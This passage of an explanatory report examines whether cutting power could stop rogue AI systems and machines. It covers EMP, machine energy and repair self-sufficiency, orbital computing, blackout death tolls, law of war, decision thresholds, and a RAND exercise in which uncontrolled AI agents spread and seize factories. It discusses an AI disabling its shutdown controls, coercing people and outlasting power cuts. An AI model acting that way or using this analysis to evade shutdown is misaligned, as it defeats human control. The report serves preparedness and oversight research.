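The conditions are hard to meet together. Creating strong fields over 10% of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, and Vermeer expects a global effect to require hundreds. Warning other governments might prevent retaliation, but it would take time and give up the advantage of acting alone. Targeting only data centres would take fewer weapons, but those are the buildings most likely to be well shielded.

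Vermeer therefore doubts that EMP is a viable option. If people know where the AI is running and don't need a worldwide effect, he suggests they could cut power to a group of data centres or a whole region instead. His main analysis leaves out power cuts because it covers only measures with global reach. He also urges governments to plan with other countries before a crisis, so that each could act quickly within its own borders.

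## Machines that gather energy and repair themselves

Cutting off electricity, fuel or parts works only while machines depend on people for these supplies. Some machines already collect all the energy they use, which is the lowest of the three degrees of self-sufficiency.

The higher degrees of self-sufficiency, in repair and in manufacture, are harder to reach. Machines are self-sufficient in repair if they can replace their own or each other's broken parts without human help. To be self-sufficient in manufacture, they would have to make every part from raw materials and assemble new machines.

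| System | Degree reached | Status in late 2026 | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, a solar aircraft | energy | long test flights | launch crews, repairs |
| Wave Glider and Saildrone, uncrewed boats | energy | products in use | cleaning, repairs |
| Drone that charges from power lines | energy, while the lines are live | demonstration | the grid |
| Walker S2, a humanoid robot | swaps its own batteries | on sale | electricity, repairs |
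| Truss Links, robots built from identical bars | part of repair | demonstration | parts, charge, commands |
| Satellites with AI chips | energy | test satellites | launches, replacements |
| A complete supply chain without people | manufacture | does not exist | – |

### Solar aircraft and ocean drones

Zephyr, an aircraft made by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, flew for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes without landing, according to AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight*. The flight ended on 28 April 2025. FlightGlobal adds that Zephyr took off in Kenya and flew to Australia. A blackout in either country would not have affected its energy supply.

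The Engineer's *Airbus's new Zephyr aircraft makes 26-day record maiden flight* gives the weight of an earlier version as 75 kg and its wingspan as 25 m. Solar panels on the wings power the flight and charge batteries for the night. This works because an aircraft with long wings needs very little power to stay level:

power = weight × speed ÷ glide ratio

The glide ratio is how many metres an aircraft travels forward for each metre it sinks with its motors off. Zephyr weighs 735 newtons. If it flies at 20 metres a second with a glide ratio of 25, it needs about 590 W to stay at the same height, or 8 W per kilogram, before losses in the motors and propellers. If its wings hold 20 square metres of panels that turn 22% of sunlight into electricity, the panels produce about 4.4 kW at midday. That leaves plenty to store for the night, but 4.4 kW is too little to run one eight-GPU server.

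Most other solar aircraft have flown for days rather than months. Sceye (2026), an American company, says its solar airship spent more than 12 days travelling from New Mexico to the sea off Brazil, running on batteries at night. *Solar plane soars to 47,600 ft, on target to fly 100 hours* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes a 29-hour flight over Fuerteventura by ApusNeo, which has an 18 m wingspan. By early November it was in the air again and had logged 80 hours. The National's *Abu Dhabi firm breaks own record for longest autonomous flight* (2026) reports that a solar aircraft was used in a three-month wildfire campaign.

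Solar aircraft don't need fuel, but they still wear out and can't repair themselves in flight. Long flights can also end in the loss of the aircraft. Zephyr's previous record flight, in 2022, lasted 64 days and ended when the aircraft came down unexpectedly in Arizona. Ars Technica's *Solar drone with jumbo jet wingspan broke a flight record* (2026) reports that a solar drone with a 72 m wingspan crashed into the sea in May after eight days in the air.

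Gathering enough energy is easier for boats because the water holds them up. Waves propel the Wave Glider, made by the American company Liquid Robotics. Its surface float is tethered to hinged fins several metres below, which turn the float's rise and fall into forward motion. Solar panels run the electronics. One Wave Glider reached Australia from California in 2012 after about a year at sea. Saildrone's boats use the wind instead, and in 2019 one sailed around Antarctica in 196 days. Navies and scientists routinely use both kinds of boat. But a Wave Glider moves at about walking pace, and barnacles slow it further until somebody cleans them off.

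### Why a quadcopter can't stay up on sunlight

A quadcopter has no wings, so its propellers have to push air downwards constantly. The drones in the invented region draw 400 W in flight. If each weighs 4 kg, that is 100 W per kilogram, more than ten times the estimate for Zephyr.

The power available from a panel is

solar power = panel area × sunlight × efficiency

Bright midday sunlight delivers about 1,000 W per square metre. A panel 50 cm square that is 22% efficient therefore produces 55 W, about a seventh of what the drone needs. To hover on sunlight alone, the drone would need 1.8 square metres of panels, even at noon and even if the panels weighed nothing.

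A small panel barely helps during a flight either. Supplying 55 W would by itself extend the drone's flight from 24 minutes to 28. But if the panel weighed 300 g, it would raise the power needed to hover from 400 W to 446 W, because hovering power is proportional to weight^1.5 for the same propellers. The flight would then last less than 25 minutes.

Very large, light panels can get around this. In 2018 a team at the National University of Singapore flew a quadcopter on solar power without a battery. It carried 148 solar cells and weighed 2.6 kg, but measured about 4 square metres, and being so large and light would make it hard to fly in wind.

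An ordinary quadcopter does much better if it lands to recharge from a solar panel. A 55 W panel collects 220 Wh a day at the yield used earlier for the region's homes (4 kWh a day per kilowatt of panels). About 187 Wh reaches the battery, enough for one 24-minute flight. In a dark winter, the drone could fly once every three or four days. These figures are optimistic because a panel lying flat on a drone catches less sun than a tilted one on a roof.

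A fleet of solar quadcopters that lost every outside source of energy might make about a fifth of its normal flights in good weather. The drones would have to spend most of the day in the open, where people could find and collect them. If they could return to panels on the ground, each drone would need about 1.3 square metres of panel to keep making five flights a day. The whole fleet's panels would cover less than a fifth of a football pitch.

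A data centre could also run on its own solar panels, but the array would be too large to hide. In good conditions, the region's 100 MW site would need about 600 MW of panels, covering 2.7 square kilometres, and enough batteries to last through the night.

### Charging from power lines and swapping batteries

In 2024 researchers at the University of Southern Denmark demonstrated a drone that recharges from overhead power lines. It uses its own sensors to find a line, flies up to it and clamps a gripper around the cable. The alternating current in the cable produces a changing magnetic field, which induces a current in the drone's charging circuit. In an outdoor test on a live line, the drone alternated between flying and recharging for several hours without human help.

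A fleet that charged this way wouldn't need helpers or charging stations, but it would depend on the grid more directly than the region's drones do. A dead line carries no current, so it has no magnetic field to charge from. But if the grid company kept one line live for a hospital, drones could charge anywhere along it, and guarding the sockets would no longer be enough.

Some humanoid robots can swap their own batteries. UBTech, a Chinese company, showed its Walker S2 doing this in July 2025. The robot walks to a charging station, takes a flat battery out of its back and puts in a fresh one. It carries two batteries, so it can stay on during the swap, which the company says takes about three minutes. UBTech began delivering the robots in larger numbers later that year.

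Swapping batteries lets a robot work for longer than a single charge allows. The robot Spot runs for 90 minutes on a charge, while shifts in factories and warehouses commonly last 10 hours (The Irish Times, *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment*, 2026). With seven charged batteries, a robot like Spot could work a full shift.

The station still needs electricity, so a power cut would stop these robots once they had used up the charged batteries. But a robot that can handle its own batteries might also learn to change a drone's battery or connect a generator. That would remove one weakness of a drone fleet that has no human helpers, although no humanoid has yet been shown to keep a fleet of other machines running.

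### Robots that use other robots' parts

Repairing a broken robot is much harder than swapping its battery. The most direct attempt at self-repair comes from Columbia University. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that grow and replace parts by attaching pieces from their surroundings or from other robots. *Science Advances* published the work in July 2025.

The robots consist of identical bars called Truss Links. Each bar weighs 280 g, can lengthen from 28 cm to 43 cm, and has a magnet at each end. A single bar can only crawl backwards and forwards. Three can form a triangle that steers around obstacles, and six can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, which moves by toppling over. A tetrahedron that picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick went down a slope about two-thirds faster.

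In the repair experiment, the robot replaced its walking stick. It attached itself to a spare bar and let go of the old one, which rolled away. It then toppled twice to get into position and had picked up the spare after just over three minutes.

People supplied nearly everything else. They made the bars, charged the batteries and left the spare within reach. An operator controlled the robot from a keyboard, partly by starting prepared sequences of movements. The researchers also designed the course, including the slope that the robot needed in order to pick up the spare.

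This help mattered a great deal. The team adjusted the course over 37 attempts to form a tetrahedron, while the operator practised. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. In 2,000 simulated runs with random movements, no tetrahedron formed. A finished robot could help form others by lifting their bars into place, but this worked in only three of the last ten attempts.

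The old bar wasn't broken, either. The team made it retract its magnets and let go by triggering a sequence that normally runs when a bar's battery is low. A crushed bar, or one whose electronics had suddenly failed, might stay attached. The robot also replaced the whole bar rather than repairing it, so it would still need people to make more bars.

Wyder and colleagues call practical uses "distant but inevitable". Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, argues in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* that people won't be able to maintain all the robots they come to depend on. That is a good reason to develop self-repair, but it doesn't mean self-repair will arrive soon.

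Even this limited kind of repair could greatly prolong a fleet's life. Suppose each of the region's 1,000 drones consisted of ten interchangeable modules, and each breakdown ruined only one module. At two breakdowns a day, the fleet would last 500 days if nobody reused the good modules. If the drones could reuse all of them, the fleet's 10,000 modules would last 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years.

Real drones would do much worse, because a crash usually breaks several parts and each can be replaced only by a part of the same type. The batteries also age together, so those salvaged from crashed drones would be nearly as worn as the ones they replaced.

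### Why chips and battery cells are the hardest parts

Machines already help make other machines. 3D printers produce drone frames, and the Japanese company Fanuc uses its own robots to build more robots. But people deliver many of the components and fix the equipment when it fails. To do without people, machines would also have to make the components, and chips and battery cells are probably the hardest to make.

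An advanced chip goes through roughly a thousand manufacturing steps, and errors accumulate. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, only about 37% of the chips would work. At 99%, fewer than one in 20,000 would. Factories get good results because engineers spend years finding and correcting small faults, and much of what they learn is never recorded in manuals.

The equipment for making chips is as hard to build as the chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine contains about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. Mainly for this reason, the blogger dnhkng predicts in *The Silicon Leash* that even a superhuman AI would depend on human-run chip supply chains for at least 10 to 20 years. This is one person's estimate, and it matters less for machines that can run on older, simpler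 chips.

Battery cells have fewer parts but must be made very precisely. Factories coat metal foils with thin layers of material, stack or roll them, and add a liquid that reacts with moisture, so the air has to be extremely dry. A stray metal particle can cause a short circuit. The factories also need very pure chemicals, which come from other specialised plants.

Plans for industry on the Moon also leave electronics until late, even though shipping anything from Earth is expensive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises one plan in his newsletter. The plan has six generations of equipment. The first makes gases, water, simple alloys and solar cells, and only the sixth makes all of its own electronics.

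Machines that built their own chips would also be easier to stop by cutting power. A drone that runs on a small solar panel is much harder to stop than an industry that can make drones. A large chip factory can draw about as much electricity as the region's data centre, so people could find it just as easily. Production also doesn't recover as soon as power returns. Samsung's chip factory in Austin shut down during the Texas power cuts of February 2021 and took weeks to return to normal.

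### How soon could machines run a whole supply chain?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has proposed an exact test for full self-sufficiency. AI systems would pass if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every person suddenly died. They would need robots to run the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and construct buildings to house the chips. In January 2026 Cotra wrote that such AI systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

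The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects it to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), he puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra suspects that software is the main problem. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots far more capable, and manufacturers could build more of the same kind. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robots lack the sense of touch that human hands have. A person can also work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week has to go back to the factory.

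Lee's evidence comes largely from robots that already work in public. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's robots delivering lunch along pavements and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but most places still don't have the robots. Lee suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back. His example is less relevant to a government at war or a rogue AI, because either might keep robots running at a loss.

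He also doubts that machines could learn everything they needed from documents. If everyone who works in the chip industry vanished, he says, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra answers that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this unwritten knowledge before anything goes wrong, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. She also thinks AI might skip ordinary robots and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

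For power denial, how many people machines still need may matter more than when they stop needing any. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that fell to a few thousand, a rogue AI might be able to bribe or coerce enough of them. Lee doubts that thousands of people would be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. For example, if a chip factory needed material from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine.

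Damon Binder, a researcher at the American funding organisation Coefficient Giving, asks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) how fast an economy could grow once machines did all the work. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. He then uses US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from each other and what equipment each one owns.

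A fully automated economy could grow quickly because machines can build more machines, including the robots that replace workers. If it starts the year with 100 units of equipment, builds 110 more and loses 10 to wear, it ends the year with 200. Binder finds that such an economy, using American methods, could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If it reinvested only half its output, doubling would take 20 months.

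One objection is that robots can't create land, energy or raw materials, so these would become scarce and expensive. Binder replies that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even much higher costs wouldn't slow growth much. He also argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do that one. That answer works for an economy that people support, but machines cut off from human help would have no one to do the remaining task.

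In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder for a podcast from the research organisation Forethought. A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This criticism is fair if the question is when machines will become self-sufficient, because Binder assumes AGI and does not try to predict when it will arrive.

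Other sceptics doubt that factories will simply replace workers with humanoids. The Irish Times column, first published in the *Financial Times*, argues that companies don't always automate a job just because they can. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* expects AI to transform manufacturing but calls the idea of humanoids simply taking over factory jobs "cartoonish". Specialised machines could still remove most of the human labour, but they would be less able than general-purpose robots to deal with unexpected breakdowns, such as those a blackout would cause.

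Even if Cotra and Binder are right, machines couldn't build an independent supply chain in response to a blackout. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after AGI arrives, and robot production to take a few years to reach tens of millions, so the automated mines and factories would have to exist before the power was cut. A region of a million people couldn't contain all of these mines and factories unless they became far smaller and simpler than today's. For now, machines can keep running for a long time on stored and salvaged supplies, but they can't replace everything they lose.

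### Computing in orbit

Cutting power to satellites with AI chips is hard because they carry their own solar panels, which keep working during a blackout on the ground. By early December 2026, companies had launched a few small test satellites and made much larger plans.

| Project | Already flown | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | one NVIDIA H100 GPU, November 2025 | – |
| Supercomputing-1, China | one satellite, 20 September 2026 | – |
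| Google's Project Suncatcher | one satellite with four AI chips, 1 October 2026 | two satellites in 2027, later clusters of 81 |
| Orbital, an American startup | – | first satellite in April 2027 |
| SpaceX's Starmind | – | up to one million satellites |

Starcloud trained a small AI model on its GPU, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. China's Supercomputing-1 satellite processes its own images of the Earth, but Tom's Hardware's *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite* calls it "a far cry" from an orbital data centre. Orbital's first satellite will test how well GPUs run in orbit, according to TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres*.

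Google's satellite has about as much computing power as one server. Its chips can run for only about 15 minutes before shutting down to cool, a Google director told *The New York Times*, as cited by Scripps News. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts the output of the satellite's solar panels at about 1 kW, less than a tenth of what an eight-GPU DGX B300 server draws. Google estimates that orbital AI clusters could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices, now $1,500 to $2,900 per kilogram, fall to about $200, according to the same article.

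SpaceX's plan is far larger. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, a Live Trading News article that takes the licence terms from trade publications, reports that the FCC licensed the project on 25 November. Each satellite would supply its computers with an average of 175 kW, so 571 of them would match the region's 100 MW data centre. SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first satellite in orbit and until 2040 to finish the system, which the article calls "almost entirely unbuilt".

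Cooling is one obstacle, because heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, cites a figure of 13,000 square feet of radiator panels per megawatt. At that rate, each SpaceX satellite would need about 210 square metres.

Satellites that supply their own energy still can't repair or replace themselves. If each lasted five years, a group of 571 would need about 114 replacements a year. Stopping rocket launches would therefore reduce the group's computing capacity over several years. Launches can also stop by accident. Saxena reports that a Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November, destroying 40 satellites, and that Falcon 9 launches from Florida had also paused for at least six weeks.

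An orbital data centre also needs links to the ground to do anything useful there. SpaceX plans for its satellites to communicate by laser and send their traffic through Starlink, its existing internet network. People could shut down every Starlink ground station in the invented region, but the satellites could pass the traffic to stations in other countries. SpaceX could block the traffic or order the satellites to shut down, as long as it still controlled them. That would be a software stop command, with the same weaknesses as on the ground.

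Orbital computing could therefore make it harder to stop robots that depend on a remote link. A robot with its own satellite terminal could keep receiving instructions from a server in orbit after every data centre and phone mast in the region had stopped working. It would still have to recharge, so a power cut would stop it at about the same time as a robot that does its own computing.

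## Harm to people and the decision to cut

A power cut that stops drones or servers can also stop water pumps, boilers and oxygen machines. To weigh the harm a blackout would cause against the harm it would prevent, officials need an estimate of how many people it would kill. They also have to decide when to act, often before anyone knows how dangerous the machines are.

### What fails, and in what order

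Most essential services have some backup, so they fail at different times. The times below are typical of a modern city, but individual buildings can do much better or worse.

| Service | When it usually fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts, traffic lights, home oxygen machines | at once, or within hours | small batteries or none |
| Heating | at once, though homes take hours or days to get cold | even gas boilers need electricity for pumps and controls |
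| Mobile phones | within hours | the batteries at the masts run down |
| Tap water | at once in tall buildings, a day or two later elsewhere | pumps can't refill the water towers |
| Food | after about four hours in a fridge, several days in shops | no refrigeration, card payments or fuel for deliveries |
| Hospitals | after one to several days | the generators run out of fuel |

When one service fails, it can also cause others to fail. After Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, only 9 of the island's 68 hospitals had their power back a month later, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Dialysis centres, which clean the blood of people with kidney failure, appear to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working telephones. Some had to bring in generators and water filters from the US mainland. In *The impact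 of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease*, an emergency worker says the water stopped whenever the pump ran out of diesel. Five of the study's ten communities had no tap water for more than three months.

Water would also be the hardest supply to replace in the invented region. A million people eat roughly 1,000 tonnes of food a day, which 50 lorries could deliver, but an emergency ration of 15 litres of water each would take 500 tankers a day. Leaving the waterworks on would be much easier, and might take 5 MW, or 0.5% of the region's normal electricity use. But someone would have to keep drones from charging there, as with a hospital left on the grid.

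### How many people blackouts have killed

Officials can count the deaths that doctors and coroners attribute to a disaster, but this misses many people whose death certificates mention only a heart attack or diabetes. The alternative is to calculate excess deaths:

excess deaths = deaths observed − deaths expected without the disaster

This includes the hidden deaths, but the result depends on how well researchers can predict the expected number.

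The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 lasted about ten hours, in mild weather. Officials reported eight deaths, half of them from causes such as carbon monoxide poisoning and fires. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 excess deaths in Spain on that day and the next two, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, and finds no clear increase in Portugal. Over the whole week the Spanish estimate falls to 72, with a range that includes zero, so some victims may have been very frail people who died a few days early. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, an earlier analysis using a different model, gives similar figures for Spain, with 84 excess deaths on 29 April and 83 on 30 April.

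Texas lost power during a severe freeze in February 2021. The state's final count was 246 deaths. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 of them were from hypothermia, 19 from carbon monoxide poisoning, and 25 from an existing illness that got worse, for example when dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped. The state health department, Texas DSHS (2021), counted a death only if a medical certifier had linked it to the storm.

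BuzzFeed News instead calculated excess deaths, with a best estimate of 702 for the worst week alone and a range of 426 to 978, according to KUT's *Texas Winter Storm Death Toll Could Be Much Higher* (2021). Neighbouring states that had the storm without the widespread outages showed no such rise, which suggests that the power cuts made the cold much deadlier. Experts cited in Texas Public Radio's *Texas puts final estimate of winter storm death toll at 246* (2022) say it may never be possible to account for every death. Even with carers nearby, residents of the 231 Texas nursing homes that reported losing power or water died at a higher rate than residents of the others, according to *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*.

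Puerto Rico's first official count after Hurricane Maria was 64 deaths. The government later raised it to 2,975, after commissioning a study of excess deaths. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* mentions a Harvard survey that put the toll at perhaps 4,645, but the survey covered only about 3,300 households and its estimate ranged from 793 to 8,498. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that estimated 3,000 to 3,500.

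The study's own comparison with the same months a year earlier shows only 1,650 more deaths, which understates the toll because many people had left the island. The death rate rose from 500.9 to 567.8 per 100,000 people, or nearly 2,200 extra deaths in a population of about 3.26 million. The wind and floods caused some of the deaths, so all these totals overstate the blackout's toll. But most residents waited more than 200 days for electricity, and deaths from diabetes, heart disease and sepsis all increased.

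The estimates for Iraq after the 1991 bombing are the largest and the least certain. The Los Angeles Times article *170,000 Iraqi Children Face Death, Health Study Finds* reports a Harvard team's 1991 forecast. The team blamed the loss of electricity, which Iraqis needed to purify water and treat sewage. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (1992) used a survey of 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households to estimate that there were about 46,900 excess child deaths in the first eight months of 1991. The campaign group CESR attributes 110,000 civilian deaths to the destruction of infrastructure, 70,000 of them among children under five.

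Estimates for the following years also include the effect of United Nations sanctions. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* contrasts one study's estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 child deaths between 1991 and 1998 with another's of no more than 68,000 by 1996. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued that the Iraqi government had manipulated an influential survey and that child mortality had not risen much under the sanctions.

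Nobody can separate the blackout's share of these deaths from the effects of war, uprisings and sanctions, but it is clear how a blackout could have contributed. An analysis on ReliefWeb finds that diarrhoea and respiratory illness caused most of the rise in child deaths and lists contaminated water among the underlying causes.

| Blackout | Time without normal power | Estimated deaths | Deaths per million people |
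|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | about ten hours | 167 | 4 |
| Texas, 2021 | up to several days | 246 certified, or 702 excess | 8 or 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | more than 200 days for most residents | 2,975 | 900 |
| Iraq, 1991 | months | 110,000, disputed | 6,000 |

At these rates, a ten-hour blackout in mild weather would kill about four people in the invented region, and one lasting most of a year would kill about 900. The real number would depend on the weather, the age of the population and how much help arrived.

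### Would a year without power kill most Americans?

Campaigners for better protection of the US grid often claim that a year-long national blackout could kill up to 90% of the population. The figure goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, described an unpublished novel called *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans die within a year of an EMP attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a congressional commission on EMP, replied that it was in the correct range. He reasoned that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population at the time.

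Graham was estimating how many people the country could feed without modern industry. He had no model of how a blackout would unfold, and he made little allowance for repairs or foreign aid.

Critics have mostly questioned whether the whole country could lose power for so long. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute concluded that a high-altitude nuclear explosion could black out a large region but would probably not destroy transformers across the country. Power companies fund the institute and might have to pay for extra protection, so they have a financial interest in its findings.

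The institute's study doesn't show how many people would die if the power stayed off for a year. In the worst case in the table, fewer than 1% of the population died, but Puerto Rico received help from the mainland and Iraq restored part of its supply within months. Even if the 90% figure is several times too high, the blackout would still be the worst disaster in American history. A regional blackout is less dangerous than a national one of the same length, because neighbouring regions can send food and take in patients.

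### What the law of war requires

An army that cuts a region's power during a war has to follow the law of armed conflict. The main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows armies to attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A power station that serves both a city and an army base can meet this test. A station that charges military drones might fail it, because the drones could easily switch to a generator and the attacker would struggle to show a definite advantage.

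Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers disagree about how far ahead a commander must look. Most blackouts seem almost harmless if only the first few hours count, but most of the deaths in Puerto Rico came later. Many lawyers therefore argue that commanders must count any foreseeable deaths, including those from dirty water. The military advantage can also turn out to be small. The political scientist John Mueller argues in *The Perfect Enemy* that bombing Iraq's electrical facilities was unnecessary and contributed greatly to civilian deaths after the war.

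Commanders must also check what they are attacking, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Disconnecting one data centre would therefore usually be preferable to blacking out the city around it. The protocol separately protects drinking water installations and strictly limits attacks on dams and nuclear power stations.

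In 2024 judges at the International Criminal Court applied rules like these to Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid. In March they issued arrest warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June they issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The warrants concern strikes between October 2022 and March 2023. The alleged crimes are attacking civilian objects, causing excessive harm to civilians, and inhumane acts, which are a crime against humanity.

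The judges considered that even if some of the sites were military objectives, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. The finding is preliminary because a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, and Russia does not accept the court's authority. Still, the warrants suggest that a commander can't justify blacking out a country just by showing that its army also uses the grid.

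### When a government cuts its own power

The law of war probably wouldn't apply if a government cut power in its own country to stop a rogue AI, because the AI would be neither a state nor an organised armed group. The government would still have to obey its own constitution and human rights law.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone action against a serious and irreversible harm. They call for regulation of AI development, not emergency blackouts. A blackout could kill dialysis patients, who also have a right to life, so the same argument can count against a cut. If both the AI and the blackout might kill people, a government still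 has to compare the two risks.

A government has practical advantages when it cuts power at home. It can warn people, move patients and leave the waterworks running, and it can restore the power as soon as it changes its mind. California's power companies do something similar when they switch off lines in dry, windy weather to prevent wildfires. One of them, PG&E, cut off more than 700,000 customers in a single shutdown in October 2019.

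The 2021 Texas blackout shows how a deliberate cut can go wrong. Much of it was intentional, because operators disconnected customers to keep the rest of the grid from collapsing. They meant to rotate the cuts, but many homes stayed without power for days. Any government planning a one-day cut should therefore also plan for it to last a week. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, a study of the county around Houston, found that the "managed" outage hurt some communities more than others.

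### Cutting early or late

An early cut can be short, because the machines have few stores and the software has not spread. But at that stage officials have little evidence that the machines are dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, operators may have stockpiled batteries and dispersed the drones, and copies of the software may be running in other countries. A simple formula shows how this affects the decision:

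expected lives saved = (chance that the threat is real × chance that the cut works × deaths the machines would cause) − deaths from the cut

Suppose the machines would kill 1,000 people in the invented region if nobody stopped them. The other figures below are also invented.

| | Early cut | Late cut |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the threat is real | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that the cut works | 80% | 10% |
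| Length of the blackout | one day | two months |
| Deaths from the cut | 10 | 300 |
| Expected lives saved | 70 | −210 |

The early cut is the better choice here, even though nine out of ten such alarms would be false. Ten early cuts would kill 100 people and save about 800. But after three or four false alarms, residents might start hiding generators, and officials might ignore a real alarm.

The formula is also easy to abuse. If officials fear that an AI could kill all one million people in the region, the same early cut appears worthwhile even when the chance that the threat is real is only 1 in 80,000, so almost any suspicion would justify a blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a useful safeguard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They divide a path to catastrophe into steps, such as a first failure, its spread and the failure of attempts to stop it, and insist that evidence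 for one step doesn't establish the rest. If an AI copied itself to another server, that would be worrying, but officials would still need separate evidence that it could kill anyone.

Deciding beforehand how much evidence is enough to justify a cut would help, but few people have done so. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A threshold could, for example, require an operator to cut power to one building within an hour if an AI there had disabled its own shutdown controls.

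### How officials handled a simulated attack

RAND has tested how American officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were researchers.

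At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

In the first half, participants struggled most with working out who was behind the attack, because their response depended on it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both at once. Cutting power raises a similar problem, because a sudden blackout of military or communications sites could look like preparation for war.

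The participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised, protecting critical infrastructure, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots. In every run they doubted that the government could shut down vehicles, robots and control systems on a large scale. They wanted a way to shut down only the riskiest systems, but didn't know which those were, who owned them or how to reach the companies quickly. When deciding which infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors.

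One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks officials needed to coordinate a response. Participants disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise can't show whether a shutdown would work, because RAND wrote the scenario and nobody had to switch anything off. Its findings on preparation are more convincing. Even experienced officials lacked a list of machines, a way to contact their owners, and an estimate of the harm a shutdown would do. A government could prepare all three before a crisis.

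### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Governments might also threaten a cut to stop a dangerous AI project before it succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a system with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Under this system, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain decisive power over the others by building a superintelligent AI. No state would make the attempt because each would expect its rivals to sabotage it.

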